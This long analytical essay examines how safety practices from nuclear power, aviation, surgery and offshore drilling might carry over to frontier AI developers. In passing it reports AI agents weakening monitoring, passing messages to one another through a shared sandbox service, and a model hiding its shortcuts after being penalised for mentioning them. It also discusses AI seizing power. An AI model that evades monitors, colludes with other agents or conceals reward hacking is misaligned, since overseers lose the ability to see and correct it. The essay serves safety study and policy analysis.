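*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that careful records help responsible developers. American courts ask whether a company took reasonable precautions, even if the rest of its industry didn't. In 1932, for example, a court held a tugboat's owner liable for not having a working radio, even though few tugs had one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo at stake. A developer that can show how it found and fixed a problem is in a better position than one without such records. The paper also cites research with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that good documentation of governance can reduce a nuclear operator's liability.

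This argument is persuasive for problems that a company fixes, but less so for problems it finds and leaves alone. After the Pasadena explosion, audits that Phillips had ignored made its position worse. That risk may be a good incentive to fix problems, but it can equally discourage managers from looking for them.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports confidential. It has shared some with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that the agency doesn't publish them. A campaign group sued for their release, and in 1992 a federal appeals court sided with the NRC, reasoning that companies would share less if the government published what they had volunteered. As a result, people who live near a plant can't read the most critical reviews of it. A scheme for AI could send technical details quickly and privately to other developers and publish a plain account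 of each serious incident.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reports also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not publicly identify the information involved.

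Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job and he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

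Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, because details of a security flaw could help an attacker. But even if it acted fairly, other employees know only that three colleagues lost their jobs and that one of them blames conversations with an outside evaluator. Some will probably say less to the next evaluator, and even an evaluator who works on site depends on employees to explain where to look.

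Nuclear workers have more protection than AI employees. The NRC forbids plant owners to punish employees for bringing safety concerns to the agency, and forbids employment agreements that would discourage them from doing so. Workers can also speak privately to the resident inspector. SB 53 protects some AI employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not appear to cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. Lawmakers could extend the protection to reports to approved evaluators. Companies could already state in writing what staff may show an evaluator, and let someone outside management review any dismissal that involves a conversation with an evaluator.

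## Tacit knowledge: what experienced operators know but cannot write down

An evaluator who read every document at a nuclear plant would still miss some of what keeps it safe, because experienced staff know things they have never written down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this tacit knowledge. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands, for example, but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

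Robinson claims that "other people" know how to prevent disasters. An AI company can download whatever they have written down in manuals and regulations, but if much of their knowledge is tacit, the company will have to hire those people or spend time with them.

### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, small and cheap enough for any university to build. By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories where the know-how had come from. The laser suited his research because nobody could argue about whether one worked. Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that a working laser's beam could make the laboratory wall smoke.

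In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reports that nobody in these interviews had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or called a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired somebody who used to work at one. Often one visit wasn't enough, and the visitors had to go back or call with more questions. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

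The written designs left out the length of the wire connecting the laser's upper electrode to a capacitor, a heavy component that stores electric charge. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart they should be, so somebody working from one would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long for the laser to work. Somebody who had seen a working laser would instead build a metal frame to hold the capacitor up beside the electrode.

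Some of the early articles deliberately withheld details. But the builders also didn't know which details mattered, and one of them had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that it had to be very precise. A second laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. So an honest expert may leave out essential details and insist on unnecessary ones.

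Collins (2001) later defined tacit knowledge to include what people have not put into words as well as what they can't. The length of the wire is the first kind, since one sentence can convey it once somebody knows that it matters. An editorial in Nature gives another example, in which Western physicists were trying to match a Russian group's measurements. The experiment needed a greased thread, and they tried various lubricants for years before realising that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Riding a bicycle is the second kind, because no description will teach it. A company can therefore write down part of its tacit knowledge, but it often needs a visitor's questions to find out what is missing.

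### Bombs, and a lost recipe

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments have spent enormous sums recording how to make them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of the weapons and on designers' recollections. They concluded that if design work stopped and no younger designers learned from the old ones, the bomb would in an important sense be uninvented, because anyone who wanted to build one would have to repeat some of the original inventing.

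According to an article in The Independent, the original physicists underestimated the engineering needed to build an atomic bomb. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel prize, told Edward Teller that the new laboratory at Los Alamos wasn't worth joining because designing a bomb was too simple. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously.

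Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes an American experiment in the 1960s in which a weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one using only unclassified information. They produced a credible design in about three years. Nobody built it, so the experiment shows only that written sources were enough for a design on paper, which makes it weaker evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi than it seems. The British laboratories also got that far from written sources, but the devices they built looked like lasers and did not work. An AI company could similarly write a convincing set of emergency procedures that nobody there could carry out.

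The United States later lost some of its own know-how by accident. A factory in Tennessee made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for a submarine missile's warhead. It closed the production line in 1989. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads about a decade later, it had few records of the process, and nearly all the people who knew it had retired or left. Engineers built a new production line, but the material came out wrong.

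They eventually found that the modern process purified one ingredient more thoroughly than the old process had, removing an impurity that the material needed. The original workers had never known the impurity was important. Congress's auditors reported in 2009 that the problem had cost $69 million and delayed the work by at least a year. A management-of-change review might well have approved the new process, because on paper the ingredient had only become purer.

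### What the Berkeley group saw

From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which could easily have had disasters but rarely did. They spent long periods on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres, and at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California.

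On an aircraft carrier, jets may land about once a minute on a moving deck, close to other aircraft that carry fuel and weapons. Most of the crew are very young, and many leave within a few years. The Navy has a strict hierarchy, but during busy periods whoever knows most about a problem makes the decisions, even if that person is fairly junior. Any sailor on deck who sees a danger can and must stop landings, and officers don't punish a sailor who turns out to be wrong.

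Air traffic controllers made a similar shift when traffic built up. Colleagues gathered behind the busiest controller to watch the screen and point out conflicts, and the supervisor helped instead of giving orders. The normal hierarchy returned when traffic eased. By contrast, in OpenAI's September incident, an alert reached a person within minutes, but staff were then unsure whether to stop the run.

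The crew also check one another constantly. Before each landing, sailors adjust the cable that catches the aircraft to suit its weight, because the wrong setting could wreck the aircraft or let it roll off the deck. Several people call out and repeat the setting over different channels. A newcomer hears only noise, but an experienced sailor notices at once when something doesn't fit. Much of this skill is tacit, since the sailor may know that something is wrong before being able to say what.

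Aircraft carrier crews treat small irregularities as warnings. Lines of sailors walk the deck looking for loose objects, because an engine can suck in a bolt and fail. In one well-known story, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to land elsewhere until the crew found it, and the next day they praised the seaman at a formal ceremony. The messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May 2026 were a similar irregularity. Somebody reported them, but nobody stopped operations while the cause was unclear.

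A period without incidents did little to reassure people in these organisations. Diablo Canyon had more than 4,000 written procedures, yet staff still assumed that the plant could fail in ways they had never seen, and they worried about becoming complacent. Their caution makes sense, because a safeguard can fail without causing an incident that would reveal the failure.

The Berkeley research can't show that these habits prevent accidents, because the group chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with badly run ones, which might have some of the same habits. The absence of a meltdown is also weak evidence that a particular plant is safe, just as twenty years without an accident is weak evidence that a petrol depot is safe. Other researchers doubt that any habits can prevent accidents in sufficiently complicated systems. But the habits are at least plausible safeguards,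 since their absence contributed to several of the accidents described earlier. BP, for example, hardly investigated the warnings from its tower at Texas City.

### How people pass it on

Apprenticeship is the oldest way to pass on tacit knowledge. A trainee air traffic controller directs real aircraft while a qualified controller sits alongside, listens to every instruction and can take over at once. The trainee picks up what the instructor notices as well as what the instructor says. Simulators extend this to emergencies too rare or dangerous to practise on a real plant.

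Moving people between sites also transfers tacit knowledge. Collins traced twelve links between laboratories, four of which involved somebody moving for a long period. The nuclear industry arranges such contact through INPO, whose borrowed staff and visiting teams also take lessons home to their own plants. Collins later added that nobody built the laser by learning from a middleman who hadn't built one. If the same is true of safety, an AI company would learn more from a nuclear shift supervisor than from a consultant who has only read about reactors.

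Contact between rivals rarely happens unless somebody organises it. In eight of the 21 pairs among the seven British laboratories, the two laboratories did not know that both were working on the laser. They made no new contacts even after they learned of one another through Collins's interviews. When Collins later told one laboratory about useful progress at another, it did not follow that up either. AI companies have much stronger commercial reasons than these laboratories had to avoid such contact.

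Engineers also teach through stories of accidents. A rule such as "Keep the emergency pumps on" is easy to forget, or to break when it seems not to apply. An operator who knows the story of Three Mile Island will remember the misleading light, the hot pipe and the rising water level, and may recognise a similar pattern in a different plant. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI who circulated accident newsletters for years, used to say that organisations have no memory, only people do, and people move on. AI developers have plenty of stories from 2026, but staff need to hear them from people who can explain what they saw at the time and why they misread it.

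### When experience deserves trust

Experienced people can also be confidently wrong. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist, spent much of his career documenting this. Gary Klein, another psychologist, studied fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgements were usually good. In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (2009), they agreed that a person's intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

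- The environment is regular enough for available clues to predict what will happen.
- The person has practised for a long time, with prompt and clear feedback.

A commander in Klein's research led a crew into a house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire. Water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The commander ordered everyone out without knowing why. The fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. Commanders can develop this sense because fires behave regularly enough and feedback comes within minutes. The stock market is too irregular for this, so someone who has picked shares for thirty years may have no skill at it. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, because people can feel equally sure with or without real skill.

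Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor didn't wash between patients and was infecting them. An AI developer could be misled in a similar way if it penalised a model for mentioning its shortcuts, as Google did by accident. The model can then mention shortcuts less often while taking more of them.

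Reactors meet the conditions for ordinary disturbances but not for meltdowns. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had five large core melts, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At that rate of about one in every 4,000 reactor-years, an operator who spends thirty years at one reactor has less than a 1 percent chance of seeing a core melt there. The same operator will see many leaks, stuck valves and false readings, and can develop good judgement about those.

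| Judgement | Are the clues regular? | Is the feedback prompt and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| What a falling water level means at a running reactor | Yes, because the physics doesn't change and the plant rarely does | Yes |
| What to do when a core begins to melt | Fairly, though no two accidents are alike | Only in a simulator |
| Whether a coding agent's work is correct | Mostly | Often, when the code runs |
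| Whether a new model will stay within its permissions | Partly, because each model may behave differently | Only if somebody catches it when it doesn't |
| How a catastrophe caused by AI would begin | Unknown | None so far |

AI engineers have one advantage over reactor operators because their systems misbehave often and leave records. Somebody who reads agents' logs every day could see more small violations in a month than an operator sees leaks in a year. But the next model may arrive within weeks and behave differently, so that person has little time to learn before some of the clues change. If a model hides its violations, engineers also lose the feedback they would learn from. Experience with current models therefore helps people spot early signs of trouble, but nobody's intuition about an AI catastrophe, reassuring or alarming, deserves much trust.

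### Experience and safety culture at AI companies

Robinson wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with hands-on experience of keeping reactors or aircraft safe. He was well placed to notice, since Japan Today reports that he was among the company's longest-serving employees and had led the drafting of its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. This is one person's recollection, and a company of that size could employ such people without Robinson meeting them. But if he never met them, they probably had little influence on the framework.

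A few people have gone from safety-critical industries to work on AI. The engineer who wrote for MIRI came from ExxonMobil. Heidy Khlaaf, a co-author of the AI Now Institute's report on nuclear licensing, had audited safety-critical systems, including some at nuclear plants, before working with OpenAI staff on a hazard analysis of the company's coding model, Codex. They published it in 2022, before Robinson joined. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's board-level safety committee included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. The committee can ask the company to delay a release until it has fixed a problem, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever done so.

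Nakasone's background is in security, which is probably the most relevant practical experience that AI companies already have plenty of. Security staff are used to opponents who look for gaps, but most of them have not run a hazardous plant. OpenAI has advertised for somebody with three to five years of hands-on experience in manufacturing or industry, but the job was to help collect data for robots. One advertisement is weak evidence about the company's hiring as a whole, but it does show that OpenAI knows how to look for industrial experience.

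The IAEA's safety advisers introduced the term "safety culture" after Chernobyl to describe the attitudes and habits that make an organisation give safety the attention it needs. Public evidence about safety culture at AI companies comes mainly from former OpenAI employees. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, told NPR in October 2026 that the culture was "broken" (Simon, 2026). He did not blame individuals, and described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices (quoted in Constantin).

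People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of employees, because satisfied employees have less reason to write essays. Still, Leike and Robinson made much the same complaint more than two years apart, and OpenAI's own account of its September incident describes staff who hesitated to stop a run. But the company also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra despite commercial pressure, which a company with no safety culture would be unlikely to do. Other developers' cultures are harder to judge because fewer of their employees have spoken publicly, which may or may not mean that those cultures are better.

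A survey would give better evidence. After Texas City, the Baker panel collected anonymous answers from more than 7,000 people at BP's five American refineries, which let it compare refineries and see where managers and workers disagreed. No frontier developer appears to have published a similar survey conducted by outsiders. Such a survey would be inexpensive, and useful questions would include whether respondents have seen somebody stop a run because of a safety concern, and what happened to that person afterwards.

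### Habits from a different machine

Experts from other industries could also bring habits that don't suit AI. At Three Mile Island, the four operators in the control room when the accident began had all learned to run reactors in the US Navy, which taught crews never to let the pressuriser fill. Losing water is less dangerous on a submarine, because its reactor is much smaller than a power station's and gives off far less heat after a shutdown. The plant's own instructors taught the same rule, so the Navy was not solely to blame. But years of experience with a similar machine had made it feel natural to the operators to keep the pressuriser from filling, even when that was the wrong thing to do.

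A veteran of chemical plants might make comparable mistakes with AI. When a monitor stops reporting at a refinery, an engineer looks for a broken cable and rarely needs to ask whether the equipment switched the monitor off. At OpenAI in October, agents did weaken the monitoring. A veteran may also trust an AI system's old test records too much, because they are used to valves that change little from year to year. Some industrial routines may also be unnecessary, like the precise electrodes that their makers sincerely thought were needed, although a banister rail would work.

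In the MIRI essay, the former ExxonMobil engineer writes that engineers at a plant usually have years of data and a detailed understanding of what causes what, whereas frontier AI labs "have benchmarks". The engineer thinks that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people, but still finds some of the method's concepts useful, such as hidden failures.

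Kahneman and Klein note that a professional can have real skill at some parts of a job and none at others. A reactor shift supervisor's knowledge of pumps is of little use at an AI company. But the supervisor also knows how tired staff misread alarms, how a deadline weakens a review, and how to tell a serious drill from a formality. The supervisor learned these things through years of practice with prompt feedback, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions require, and they still apply at an AI company because people behave in much the same way there. The company should therefore let the supervisor redesign its shift handovers and emergency drills, and rely on its own engineers and security staff to judge what a model might do.

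They could together run what Klein calls a premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed badly and each member writes down why. It takes perhaps an hour and gets people to express worries they would otherwise keep to themselves. Passing on the rest of a supervisor's knowledge would take months of working side by side. The British physicists often failed after their first visit to a working laser, and an afternoon's tour of a nuclear plant would probably not be enough for an AI company's managers either.

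## When safety practices transfer between industries

Hospitals borrowed checklists from aviation, and the results seem to have depended on how hospitals introduced them. Offshore drilling companies built a weaker version of INPO, the nuclear industry's peer-review body.

### Checklists in the operating theatre

Pilots' checklists go back to a crash in 1935. According to *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations*, the crew took off without releasing a lock on the aircraft's controls, and two expert pilots died. Boeing then wrote checklists so that crews would not forget such steps, and aviation regulators now require them.

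The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Among other things, the team confirms who the patient is and where to cut, checks that any needed antibiotics were given within the past hour, and counts the sponges.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and major complications from 11 to 7 percent.

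Those are very large effects for a one-page checklist, and nobody knows which part of the programme produced them. Three hospitals moved antibiotics from the ward, where delays were common, to the operating room. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56 to 83 percent. Teams also began to hold short briefings. But even with the checklist, only 57 percent of patients received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked. Staff may also have tried harder because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect).

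A much larger test followed in Ontario, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and the three months after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The risk of death went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications barely changed.

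One explanation is that staff didn't really use the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using it for nearly every operation, but The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* quotes Lucian Leape, a Harvard health researcher, who thought the reports weren't credible. When researchers watched British teams, only 55 percent complied with the checks before surgery and 9 percent with those after it. In a Dutch hospital, staff completed the whole list for 39 percent of operations, and deaths fell only among those patients. Urbach and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from that result, because patients whose teams skip the list probably differ in other ways. For example, a team may skip it when a patient needs urgent surgery.

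Another possibility is that Ontario copied the checklist without the things that had made it work. The province required no formal team training. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that found big effects combined a checklist with extensive training, or used a much longer checklist that covered the patient's whole stay.

Leape also thought three months was too short for an effect to appear. This is less convincing, because Haynes and colleagues started counting in the first week of use and still found deaths down by almost half.

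The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, with no control group, and hospitals that volunteer for safety research are unlikely to be typical. Journals are also more likely to publish successes than failures. The checklist may still be useful, however, because the margin of error in Ontario's result runs from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a slight rise. That rules out a halving but not a smaller, worthwhile improvement.

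Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* describes a voluntary twelve-step programme in which hospitals adapted the surgical checklist, tried it on a small scale, and had coaches watch teams use it. Fourteen hospitals completed the programme.

| Hospitals | How the checklist arrived | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cities, 2007–08 | Local leaders, training and visits from researchers | 1.5% | 0.8% |
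| Ontario, 101 hospitals | Compulsory public reporting | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| South Carolina, the 14 that finished | Voluntary, with testing and coaching | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| South Carolina, the other 44 | Did not complete the programme | 3.5% | 3.71% |

The rows cover different mixes of operations, so only the change within each row is informative. The South Carolina researchers put the difference between the two groups at 22 percent, but part of that comes from the rise in deaths at the other 44 hospitals. Hospitals that finish a twelve-step programme are also probably better managed to begin with. In Scotland, which introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, surgical deaths fell by 36.6 percent in relative terms, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

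Urbach and colleagues complained in 2014 that nobody had tested the surgical safety checklist in a randomised trial. *Mortality trends after voluntary checklist-based surgical safety collaborative*, on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, reports that randomised trials have since found fewer deaths and complications, while results in everyday use are mixed. The most likely explanation is that the checklist works when staff use it properly, but that ordering them to use it does not make them do so.

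Turley, Elam and Brindle (2023), in *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*, interviewed 51 surgeons, nurses, anaesthetists and administrators about what makes staff take the checklist seriously. Many valued being able to change it. One British team moved the discussion of expected blood loss to before the anaesthetic, because matching blood takes at least an hour and the discussion had been happening too late. A New Zealand team deleted a question about whether anyone had checked the anaesthetic machine, which some staff found insulting because somebody already had that job. The first change clearly made patients safer. The second removed a redundant check, and only a team that knows its own work well can tell whether it needs that redundancy.

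Macrae and Stewart (2019) argue in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?* that hospitals also misunderstood the practices they copied. Airline checklists are for crews who have already trained together for emergencies and learned a standard way of communicating, but hospitals hoped the checklist would create such teams. Similarly, England's health service collects more than two million incident reports a year, and reporting has almost become an end in itself, whereas nuclear companies have trained investigators who use a report as the start of their work.

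AI companies could easily make both mistakes. If a law required developers to state how often they carry out a hazard analysis, they would probably report a figure close to 100 percent, as happened in Ontario. The new duties to report AI incidents will do little unless somebody has the time and skill to investigate the reports.

### A version of INPO for oil rigs

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and causing the worst offshore oil spill in American history. President Obama appointed a commission to investigate. That August, Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* reported that the commission might propose a self-regulating body modelled on INPO, in addition to strong federal regulation.

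Nuclear executives encouraged the idea. Michael Morris, who chaired the electricity company American Electric Power, said INPO succeeded because chief executives were involved. He always knew what was going on at the company's two reactors, but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. He thought that if the offshore industry had had a similar body, drilling companies would have shared lessons about well pressure long before the accident.

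The commission recommended such a body in January 2011. It wanted the new organisation to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, because lobbying for oil companies and judging their safety are hard to combine. Two months later, the institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation.

The center publishes guidance on good practice, collects members' incident data, and accredits the firms that audit offshore companies' safety management. It differs from INPO in several ways. Offshore companies hire their own auditors from the accredited firms instead of facing a team from rival companies, and no chief executive has to explain a bad grade to the others. Unlike the center, INPO is separate from its industry's lobbying group. Many smaller offshore companies also never joined the center.

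The oil companies had less reason to accept anything stricter. BP's accident did hurt them, because the government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf for several months. But BP paid most of the bill, which came to more than $60 billion. No law made its rivals contribute, whereas the Price-Anderson Act would make other reactor operators contribute after a reactor accident. Oil companies also compete for the same fields, guard what they know about drilling them, and can move their rigs to another country.

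AI developers resemble the oil companies here more than the electricity companies of 1979. If they design their own INPO, it will probably look like the offshore center. It is hard to know whether the center has made drilling safer, because disasters on that scale are so rare that a decade or so without one doesn't prove much.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some industries could not prevent disasters however hard they tried. He sorted systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they were. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, problems spread before anyone can intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff usually have time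 to fix problems. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and at Three Mile Island several small faults combined in a way the crew couldn't understand.

Perrow argued that more safeguards don't solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can interact. He thought better management couldn't solve it either, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires people who follow a drilled plan without arguing, and no organisation could do both. He called serious accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems "normal" because he believed they were inevitable, though rare. He wanted to give up nuclear power altogether.

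The Berkeley researchers disagreed. The aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers they had studied switched between the two ways of working, which is roughly what Perrow thought impossible. Dulac, Marais and Leveson doubt that these are fair counterexamples. A pilot who misses a landing on the carrier can fly round and try again, and controllers keep aircraft miles apart, so both systems have slack that a reactor lacks.

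In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with the Berkeley group's by studying American nuclear weapons, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion and so seemed to support the Berkeley view. He found many near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better, and the wiring fault illustrates why, because a safety device nearly launched the aircraft.

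Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow's followers can explain any clean safety record by saying the accident hasn't happened yet, and their opponents can blame any accident on a lapse in good habits. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two theories as complementary, which seems right for practical purposes, because both imply that simpler systems with more slack are safer.

AI developers have some choice about how complex and how tightly coupled their systems are. They can make a system simpler by removing services that sandboxes share, like the one through which OpenAI's agents cooperated. They can loosen the coupling by holding an agent's code until a monitor has checked it. Competition discourages these changes, because slack looks like waste to a company trying to release a model before its rivals do.

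### Seven conditions for a successful transfer

Ee and colleagues recommended layered defences because of features that AI shares with other hazardous industries. These features are good reasons to want safety practices, but they don't make the practices work. The history of these practices suggests that seven conditions do, and frontier developers don't yet fully meet any of the seven.

Engineers need a validated model of the system, meaning a description of how it works that they have checked against measurements. An airliner may well have something broken, and such a model makes it possible to list which faults crews can fly with and under what conditions. Macrae and Stewart describe this list, which is sometimes more than 400 pages long. An AI developer could not write an equivalent list for its safeguards, because nobody can calculate how much more dangerous an agent becomes when one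 monitor is down. Developers do understand their networks and access rights fairly well. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers who can't model a system may restrict its surroundings until they can, and a sandbox with a single connection is one way to do that.

The design also has to stay the same long enough for people to learn from it. Macrae and Stewart found that many methods borrowed from industry assume a stable process that staff can improve. In hospitals, systems for prescribing drugs and supplying operating theatres with equipment worked properly only about 80 percent of the time, so hospitals often first had to design a process. AI models change within weeks, but a developer could choose to keep the surrounding system much the same for years, including the sandbox, the alert procedure and the list of people who can approve a restart.

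People can learn from failures only if the failures are survivable and leave evidence. Aviation became safe partly because each crash left the rest of the world's aircraft flying and usually left a flight recorder in the wreckage. The AI break-ins of 2026 also did limited harm and left transcripts. A permanent loss of control over a very capable AI would not be survivable in the same way, and people could not investigate it afterwards. People can learn little from even small failures if a model hides them.

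In most of the older industries, the hazard doesn't react to the barriers. Hospitals are a partial exception, because bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but that generally takes years. An AI agent can find a way round a restriction within hours, so a hazard that doesn't react is the condition for transferring safety practices that AI fails most clearly. In computer security, human attackers also adapt to defences, so experts repeatedly attack their own defences instead of relying on last year's tests.

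Someone must have the power to stop work and know when to use it. Workers on Deepwater Horizon had the right to stop a job they thought unsafe. But when a pressure test on the well gave an abnormal result on the evening of the explosion, the crew and BP's supervisors convinced themselves it had a harmless explanation and continued working. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is better than a general right to stop work because it specifies what to do when people are unsure. No outsider has comparable power to stop a training run.

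Companies watch one another more closely when they share the loss from an accident. After an AI disaster, developers would all face public anger, but they would not all have to pay for the damage. Congress could require them all to contribute to the compensation, as it did for reactor owners.

Finally, safety work takes time and money. Macrae and Stewart were struck by how many dedicated staff other industries assign to it, while hospitals tend to rely on many local projects. AI developers have plenty of money but little time. A company as rushed as the one Robinson described is likely to adopt a practice only on paper, as many of Ontario's hospitals may have done.

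### Achiam and Byrnes

People in AI had argued about borrowing safety practices for years before Robinson resigned. In 2021 Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who later headed the company's mission alignment work, wrote on Twitter that AI could become safe by adopting the best practices of other engineering fields. Achiam said that people worried about human extinction had rejected those practices, and called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" such clever people had ever made. A year later Achiam added that somebody should write a proper specification, with hundreds of pages on how an AI should behave in each kind of use and how much error to tolerate.

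Steven Byrnes, one of the people Achiam was criticising, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes had worked as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do whatever a very capable person can. The argument goes roughly like this:

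1. Engineers who build such equipment know exactly what it must do and in what conditions.
2. They understand it well enough to predict its performance from its parts, and they use tests to check the predictions, not just to get a pass.
3. Nobody can specify what an AGI should do. Its value would lie in doing things that nobody has thought of, such as founding a company in an industry that doesn't exist yet.
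4. Nobody understands AI well enough to make the predictions either.
5. Yet the first AGIs with a real chance to seize power would have to behave well the first time. Safe tests beforehand could not reproduce that situation, just as nobody could try out the sensor inside the sun's atmosphere before launch.
6. The engineers' methods are the only known way to get something right the first time in a very new situation. They are therefore the minimum for AGI, even though nobody knows how to apply them.

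Byrnes and Achiam both want AI to meet the standards of serious engineering, so they agree more than their tone suggests. They disagree about whether writing a long specification now helps achieve that. Byrnes thinks it wastes time, and that the companies racing to build AGI lack the culture and time for this kind of engineering and generally don't want to do it.

Byrnes rejects the idea that a specification only needs to list what an AI must not do, such as breaking the law. The argument is that a clever AI that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes however long the list is, while for an AI that obeys its spirit, one line against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages. The second claim seems to overlook that people who mean well still disagree about what counts as bad, and a well-meaning AI can learn from a long list which answer its developer wants. But Byrnes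 is right that the list doesn't produce the good intentions.

Another objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can keep learning as they go. Byrnes compares this to setting off a series of nuclear bombs, each slightly larger than the last, to test whether one would ignite the atmosphere. Small steps help only if a small failure comes before the fatal one. Developers learned from small failures in 2026, which is some evidence for the gradual view but doesn't show that a fatal failure would also be preceded by a smaller one.

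Several commenters on Byrnes's essay defended more modest borrowing from other industries' safety practices. One pointed out that companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, covering requests for medical advice or help with weapons, so readers who trust current trends more than abstract arguments may not be persuaded by the essay. Another wanted very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes replied that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still crash at speed in cold rain. Language models can be reliable in familiar situations, but people keep finding unusual prompts that make them misbehave.

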